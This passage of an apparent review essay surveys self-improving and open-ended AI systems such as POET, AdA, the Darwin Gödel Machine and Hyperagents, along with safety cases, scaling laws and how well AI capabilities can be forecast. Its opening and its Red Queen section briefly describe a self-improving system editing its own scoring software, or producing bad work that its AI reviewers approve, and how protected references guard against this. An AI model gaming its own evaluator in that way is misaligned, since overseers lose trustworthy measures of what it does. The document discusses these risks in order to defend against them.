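Safeguards may also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can pass every check before an update and then do things its monitors were not designed for, so someone has to recheck the monitors after each change. If the system can revise the software that scores it, a better score may only reflect an easier test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new scoring software on the same frozen versions of the system and comparing both with a protected reference that the system can't alter.

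Sheth and colleagues also propose research on restricting the search itself. Developers could keep exploration close to behaviours they know are safe, or limit how much more complex each artifact can be than the last. They could also update a system's safety training as it learns, and have testers attack the whole process as it unfolds. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they don't say how capable a system must be or how often it should be audited. They ask companies to test their safeguards and assess catastrophic risks with outsiders, and funders to support safety research. They also call for public consultation.

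AI companies have begun to take up some of these ideas for ordinary model development. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will delay or withhold it, voluntarily or because the law requires it, if they see signs of trouble.

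Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related plan, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected. This partly supports earlier and more frequent reviews. Westover also objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. This objection is harder to answer because, if it is right, reviewers under commercial pressure may approve models on weak arguments, however often they meet.

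## Do today's systems keep gaining new abilities?

How long reviewers have to keep checking a system depends on how long it keeps gaining abilities. If it stops gaining them after a month, its developers can test the final version thoroughly and rely on the results. Several research groups have built systems intended to keep gaining abilities, but some levelled off for reasons that are now fairly well understood.

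A rising test score is not enough to show that a system has gained new abilities. A program that fixes 50% of the software faults in a benchmark, up from 20%, has become better at a task that its developers chose and can measure. For safety, it matters more whether the program can now do kinds of things that earlier versions could not do at all, especially things nobody had listed. As with AlphaGo's improving play, there is no sharp line between getting better at a task and gaining a new ability, but researchers can look for a wider range of abilities by giving earlier versions the new tasks, or by testing the latest version on tasks unlike those it practised.

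### Systems that invent or choose their own tasks

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described a program that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards any new course that is much too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps those that differ most from earlier courses.
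2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. From time to time it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The detours turned out to be necessary. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues took courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and trained directly on each one, using the same algorithm and an equal computing budget. Direct training worked on early courses but did far worse than POET on the later ones. Gradually changing the terrain from flat ground to the finished course did not close the gap.

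The 2020 paper also proposed a way to count the new challenges a run produces. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker produced so far, and if some walker later solves it. This count comes closer to measuring growth in range than a benchmark score does, because a course that earlier walkers could already cross adds nothing to it. However, individual walkers tended to specialise, so the range grew more across the population than within any single walker.

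By this count, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. A few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, described each course, and the program ran out of combinations worth trying. The enhanced version draws the ground with a small neural network that can become more complex as the run goes on. To decide whether a course is new, the program ranks all the walkers by their performance on it and compares that ranking with those from other courses. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first among tall stumps, so stumps count as a new kind of challenge.

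The enhanced version kept producing new challenges for all 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Production slowed slightly after round 30,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to learn. They still expect the total number of challenges to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

AdA, an agent built by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, chooses its tasks from a pool its designers generated beforehand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how each task combines a three-dimensional world, a goal and some rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several short attempts and remembers what happened in each, but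 its weights don't change during testing.

During training, software estimates how far AdA falls short of the best possible result on each task it tries. The software keeps an archive of the tasks with the largest shortfalls and trains AdA on those. As AdA masters them, others replace them, so the average task becomes harder even though nobody programmed the difficulty to rise.

The 25 billion tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because they combine 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, all made from the same kinds of objects and rules. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau after about a month to the limited richness of these tasks and the size of AdA's neural network. The DeepMind team's experiments support both explanations. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than same-size agents trained on 200 million, and the larger agent benefited more from the extra tasks.

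On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as people did. But it failed at one that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation was extremely rare in its training.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

POET and AdA cannot change their own training methods, which people wrote. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program without this limit. It rewrites any part of itself once it can prove the change is beneficial. Practical AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

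Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can edit the code around the model. Each round works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
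2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well enough, more.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and select the best.

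Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not help with later modifications, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest agent, so a bad change made later improvement harder. The full system could recover from bad changes. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

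The gains also carried over to tests that were not used to develop the agents. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

The most informative test replaced the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Both used the same weights, so the better code must have drawn out ability that the model already had, an effect called elicitation. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "the system" means the whole agent, which could do things it couldn't do before, or the model inside it, which had not learned anything.

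The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change the model's weights from methods that change the "scaffold", meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Changing the weights is slower, but a gain can spread across many tasks. Changing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold, so the model ultimately limits it. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

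### Editing the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents modify their own code, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily do so. The procedure for choosing what each agent should improve is also fixed, and its designers wrote it specifically for coding.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into a single program, all of which the system can edit. They ran it on two tasks at once. The first was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The second was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. The agents practised on rewards for walking, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise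 its body as high as possible. These are the median scores on the final tests over five runs, where 1 is a perfect score for paper review:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
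| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting scores of zero for paper review exaggerate the progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. On a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, guessing would score about 0.5. The full system's lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. But the full system reached that level without anyone adapting it to the two tasks, which is what its designers wanted to show.

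They then tested whether the system had learned something general about making improvements. They took improvers from these runs, stopped them from changing further, and had each produce 50 rounds of new agents for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents reached a median score of 0.63. Agents made by the original improver stayed at 0, as did those made by improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. Transferring the improver alone gave 0.62, while transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 0.10.

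The transferred improvers had learned to record which changes had worked and to keep notes for later versions. One note recorded that a recent version had started accepting 94% of papers, and the next version's instructions set stricter grounds for rejection.

This is better evidence of growing range than a higher coding score, because the skill worked on a task nobody had prepared it for. But it seems to have sped up progress without raising the limit. When Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, it reached 0.64 with the transferred agents and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. They say their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement. The language models were frozen, and people still chose the tasks and the scoring.

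### Sharing experience and leaving records

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns nothing from agents on other branches of its family tree. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parent agents at a time share their code changes, failures and test records. With about the same number of agents, this system solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and scored 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%.

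The gap between the two methods is informative because both used the same language models. The overall rise from 20% to 71% is less informative because the experimenters switched both systems to a stronger model for the last third of the SWE-bench runs. Weng and colleagues also report that their system matched or beat the best open agents designed by people, but the human-designed agents used a different model.

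*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, sets no task. Agents run by language models live on a grid, where they need food, can reproduce and eventually die. They can also write texts that outlast them, which later agents can read and revise. The models' weights don't change, so anything that accumulates must do so in these texts. A separate AI system analyses the world without intervening. The paper reports cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts that build on earlier ones.

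It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour is new. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about governments, so agents that set one up may be repeating what was in that text. That may also be why the behaviour in TerraLingua is easy to recognise. The artificial-life researchers who watched Geb had the opposite problem, because its creatures did too little that an onlooker could recognise.

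### Fixed vocabularies and fixed checkers

POET ran out of new courses when a few numbers described the terrain, but kept producing new ones for much longer when a neural network generated it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that limits of this kind apply to AI in general, and identifies two gaps between current systems and open-ended ones.

The "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing concepts that are worth keeping. Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never met any mathematics. They doubt that any current system would form the concept of number by itself and reuse it elsewhere. For them, a new concept π is worth having if it meets two conditions across a family of related tasks. The first is that it saves more than it costs:

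L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(π) is the length of the concept's definition. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find with its search budget, and L′(f) is the length of the shortest solution it can find with that budget once the concept is available. If ten solutions each shrink from 100 symbols to 60 and the definition takes 50, the total falls from 1,000 symbols to 650. The second condition is that the system can now solve at least one task it couldn't solve before.

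Taken literally, the second condition prevents the first from testing whether a concept saves more length than it adds. Cao and Yang treat an unsolvable task as having infinite length, so the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite whenever the second holds. Applying the first condition only to tasks that were already solvable would fix this and keep the basic idea.

The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging a new concept's value. Some checks are just slow, such as drug trials that take years. A concept is harder to judge when its value appears only in questions that nobody could have asked without it. Entropy, for example, became important because it let physicists ask new questions, not because it improved their results on an existing measure. A system that keeps only what raises its current score may therefore discard concepts it would need later.

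Cao and Yang rank systems by how much they can extend their own abilities. Chatbots that only answer questions are at the bottom. Programs such as FunSearch are above them because they improve their answers, though they use a checker they can't change. DreamCoder is a level higher because it turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, but people still supply its tasks and tests. Cao and Yang put no system at the top level, which is for systems that revise both their concepts and their standards.

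*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a step towards a checker that changes by evolving AI reviewers alongside the agents whose work they judge. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, machine-written papers that fooled the old reviewer become training examples for its successors. The reviewers must still do well on a protected set of cases with known answers. Without this fixed standard, the agents could come to produce bad work that the reviewers approve.

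A fixed checker is less restrictive in some fields than in others. SWE-bench has a finite list of faults, so an agent that fixes all of them can't score any higher. A program that checks mathematical proofs can have fixed rules and still accept an unlimited number of new theorems, including theorems about newly defined concepts, although it can't identify which ones are interesting.

### Whether fixed data still sets a limit

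In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that models trained on passively collected data would soon stop improving if developers only made them larger. Mathematics is a good place to look for such a limit because it requires solutions that are new and correct.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof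 is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A mathematician who criticized an earlier release had already accepted that AI was working at this level, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that OpenAI was "fully participating in high-level research" and should follow its rules.

Models have not levelled off as a reader of the 2024 paper might have expected. The prediction may still be right, because it was about passive data, and leading developers no longer rely on that alone. Ren and colleagues describe three newer sources of training material: solutions the model writes, its judgements of its own work, and the results of acting in an environment, such as running a program to see whether it works. This material changes as the model improves, much as AlphaGo's opponents did. Hughes and colleagues had recommended this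 direction, so progress since 2024 supports their advice more than it tests their prediction. We can't tell from the manuscripts how much each part of the training contributed.

The 722 manuscripts also don't show a system gaining abilities as it works. If the model's weights stayed the same throughout, as is usual once training ends, one fixed model produced them all. The release does show that a model with a fixed range of abilities can produce hundreds of results that nobody knew it could produce. For safety, this is almost as important as continual growth, because people may spend years finding out what a finished model can do.

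### How far AI is improving AI

Leading models gain abilities from one generation to the next, but researchers at a company develop each generation. If AI took over that work, the company and its models together would come close to the self-improving system that the Darwin Gödel Machine imitates on a small scale.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

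These are higher scores on familiar kinds of work. They may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the researchers choose what the agents receive. The 46% success rate is also for short tasks, and the rate for whole projects could be lower. If a project needed three such tasks in a row and success at each were independent, an agent working alone would complete it about 10% of the time (0.46³). Still, a doubling in seven months is fast, and a researcher who can step in when an agent fails may gain a lot well before the agents can work alone.

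In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

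The October report and the November remark can both be true. Google DeepMind released several models between the two, so conditions may have changed. AI could also be doing a large share of the work while progress stays steady, if each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Only the October report is based on measurements, so the case for a speed-up at Google DeepMind is still weak. Even if the rate was steady, the company's models were still improving by its own index.

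## Can new abilities be predicted before a system is built?

If a developer knew in advance that its next model would be able to find flaws in web browsers, it could help fix the browsers first or decide not to train the model. How much anyone can know in advance depends on what they are trying to forecast:

- A score on a known test, such as the share of a mathematics benchmark that a model ten times larger will solve.
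- The date of a named ability, such as the year in which AI will solve a famous open problem.
- An ability that nobody has named. Before people experimented with GPT-3, writing Python programs was one of these.

Researchers have had the most success predicting test scores. There is also a theorem about the limits of prediction in open-ended systems, but it is easy to overinterpret.

### A theorem about undecidability

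A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly in every case and always finishes. The best-known undecidable question is Alan Turing's halting problem. No single program can correctly determine whether each possible program will eventually stop.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) proves a related result about evolving systems. In its model, a system starts in a known state, and a fixed rule determines every later state. The system is "adapted" at a given time if a short program could work out its environment from its state. For example, an organism that needs food is adapted if its genes, interpreted by the rules of biochemistry, lead it to the right square on a grid.

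They also need a measure of complexity. The length of the shortest program that prints an object won't do, because a list of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself, yet there is nothing intricate about it. They use three measures that give random data a low score:

- Sophistication divides a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures its regularities and leftover data that looks random. It counts only the length of the program.
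- Coarse sophistication also counts the length of the program, but adds a penalty if the whole description is longer than it has to be.
- Busy beaver logical depth reflects how long a computer would take to rebuild the object from a short description, on a scale set by the slowest programs of each length.

A system shows strong open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps reaching new heights and never falls back far. The theorem states that if a system's adapted states evolve in this way, no program can list the times at which they occur. In other words, if the adaptation times are computable, complexity can't keep growing steadily. For sophistication, the proof goes roughly like this:

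1. Suppose a program could calculate the time of the i-th adapted state from the number i.
2. Anyone could then describe that state by giving this program, the system's rule and starting state, and the number i. Only i differs from one adapted state to the next.
3. For infinitely many values of i, the digits of i are random, so i has no description much shorter than itself. The state has none either, because someone who had the state could run the system until it appeared and so recover i.
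4. For these values, the description in step 2 is therefore close to the shortest possible. It consists of a program of fixed length and some random digits.
5. The sophistication of these states is therefore at most a constant plus a term that grows like log log i, which comes from having to state how long i is. With logarithms to base 2, log log i is only about 8 when i is 10^100.
6. Infinitely many adapted states are therefore simple, so complexity keeps falling back and the evolution is not strongly open-ended.

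Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that any program can identify only a limited number of a strongly open-ended system's adapted states, and that no general procedure can derive the system's successive behaviours from its initial rules. These results apply most directly to abilities that nobody has named, because no program could list everything such a system will come to do.

But the theorem does not show that any particular dangerous ability is impossible to forecast or rule out. The halting problem is undecidable too, yet a programmer can easily see that a program that prints one word will stop. Likewise, a Go program that can output only legal moves will never send an email.

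The theorem also concerns idealised computations, with infinitely many possible states and no time limit. A real computer with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so a deterministic program running on it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Someone could in principle check everything the program will ever do, but this is infeasible in practice because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states. The obstacle is then the amount of computation needed, which the theorem does not estimate.

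It is unclear whether any system a computer could run meets the theorem's conditions. The one example that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give would require solving the halting problem. If a system and its environment are both computable, someone could try every short program on every state and record each time one correctly produces the environment. That would generate an endless list of adaptation times, which, by the theorem, is impossible for a strongly open-ended system. The theorem also doesn't show that decidable systems are safe, because a system could become dangerous long before its complexity stopped growing.

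### Scaling laws and test scores

Practical forecasting starts from a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. With the letters changed, it is

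L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the amount of training data.
- E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models.

If α is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters roughly halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A developer can therefore estimate the constants by training several small models, then calculate the loss of a much larger one.

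The estimates require care. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the dataset, and developers who followed this advice trained early language models on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The formula was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but they could see no law when they tried only four. They still warn that small errors compound over long extrapolations.

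Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not predict its abilities, because loss is an average over all the words the model predicts. Suppose one word in 100,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and learning it cuts the loss on those words from 5 to 0. The model has gained an ability, but its average loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a graph.

Steady improvement can also look sudden if a test has a strict pass mark. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11%, 35% and 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case: a hidden score rises smoothly with scale, but the published result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses a threshold.

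### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the choice of metric creates the apparent jumps in ability. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claimed that linear or continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". In the example of the ten digits, such a metric would be the accuracy on each digit.

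Later work found jumps that this reply doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks using a continuous metric, the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the statistic used in the 2023 reply. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic divides the total rise of 85 points by the median step of 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for calling an ability emergent, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, looks very much like a jump.

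The 2023 argument is still useful to forecasters because a finer metric can give an earlier warning. But jumps in pass-or-fail results can still be harmful. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps fails if one of them is wrong, so the damage depends on whether all ten succeed.

Chance can also affect whether and when a model gains an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size that started from different random numbers. One task was to continue a string of digits that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 and at 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run, but on average earlier in larger models.

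The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the ability by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that models identical except for their random starting numbers split into successes and failures, even on a continuous metric.

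For an ability at the edge of what a model can learn, forecasters may therefore be able to give only a probability. The experiments used simple tasks and very small models, so they don't show how much luck affects the abilities of leading models. But a developer who trains one small model and finds no sign of an ability should be cautious about ruling it out, because another training run might have produced it.

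### How large the forecasting errors are

Studies of whether test scores can be predicted appear to conflict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices.

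Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disagree that such predictions are unreliable. They skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from the amount of computing power used in training:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

In the formula −log Q = A/C^α, Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is computing power, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log Q. A model that starts at 0.4% accuracy would then reach 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases. A smooth formula can therefore produce a long period of apparent failure followed by rapid improvement.

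Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, grouped the questions in a benchmark by how quickly small models learn to answer them. They fitted a separate curve to each predictable group, rather than one curve to the whole benchmark, and used the results to estimate the full score. From eight smaller models, they predicted the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters with an average error of 1.55 points. Four existing methods had average errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points, and one of them was wrong by 13 points on one benchmark.

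Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. About 78% of the true scores fell within its forecast ranges, which were meant to contain 80%. But the network needs data from the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to begin the run.

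| Study | What it predicted | Average error (points) | Largest reported error on one benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training runs up to 6.7 times larger | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | A larger model of the same design | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | A model of a different design | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | The remaining 80% of a training run | 2.0 | 5.3 |

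These errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful in planning. The results also conflict less with the 39% figure than they seem to, because the successful forecasters limited what they tried to predict. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they kept the training recipe much the same. So performance may be fairly predictable once a model has begun to improve at a task, provided its developers don't change much else. The recipe does matter, since *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) found that adding information about a model's training data and design to the usual measures of scale reduced forecasting errors by about 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

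A dangerous ability is harder to forecast if small models almost always fail at it. Xu and colleagues' method handles questions of this kind indirectly. On one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, only about 53% of the questions belonged to predictable groups. The method estimates the score on the whole benchmark from the score on those questions, using the relationship between the two in existing models such as Qwen2-72B. This works well if a comparable model already exists, but it is much less reliable for a model that would be the first to have the ability.

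Testing small models more extensively can help predict new abilities. A model that succeeds at a task 0.4% of the time has a 67% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and its tester might conclude that it lacks the ability. The chance of failing 1,000 in a row is about 2%. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier method used repeated attempts to make accurate predictions for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, but it required a very large amount of testing.

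An error of 2 percentage points can also matter more for safety than for planning. If a developer predicts that a model will never succeed at a certain attack, but it actually succeeds 2% of the time, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another reason not to rely on these formulas for the leading models is that they mostly predict how well a model performs after initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied later, such as refining a model for specific tasks and giving it more computing power when it answers. A developer who knew a model's exact score after initial training would still have to predict how much those techniques would add.

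### Forecasts of scores by a given date

Someone who predicts a score for the end of next year also has to guess how much computing power developers will buy and what methods they will invent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most others on the panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

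The same happened with LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the expert average, but AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were of scores on known tests, so they don't show whether anyone could have foreseen an ability the tests left out.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread the early scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the score, and a later doubling takes a model from 10% to 20%. Under Krajewski and colleagues' formula, too, a model can gain very little for a long time and then improve quickly without any change in the underlying trend.

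### The date of a named ability

Forecasters did even worse at predicting when AI would solve major open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

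This is partly because a test score can be more or less closely connected to a named ability than people assume. Todd overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having the new ideas that open problems require. Even a perfect forecast of the FrontierMath score would therefore not have given Todd the right date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem.

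Forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete were more accurate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Most forecasters expected that length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's prediction of six hours seemed about right in October.

Some forecasters have overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI progress through 2027 in unusual detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies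 would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

According to Todd, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This doesn't show that company leaders are generally the best guides, because the forecasts cover one short period and largely depended on the same question, whether the faster trend would continue. If it had stopped, most of the cautious forecasters would have looked right. Bengio and colleagues thought in early 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

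The errors on mathematics matter more for safety than the ranking does. A developer or government that had planned for the survey's median date would have been decades late. Plans that depend on having time to prepare for a dangerous ability should therefore allow for the ability arriving much sooner than most experts expect.

### Abilities that nobody has named

None of these records tests whether people can foresee an ability that nobody has named. A forecaster can't be right or wrong about an event until someone has described it, so the success of the scaling formulas and the failure of the mathematics forecasts are both weak evidence on this question.

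Hu and colleagues come slightly closer to predicting new abilities. They withheld 13 of their 66 tasks while training the forecasting network, and it predicted performance on those tasks better than older methods did on tasks they had been fitted to. But the network needed each model's early scores on the withheld tasks, so the tests had to exist already.

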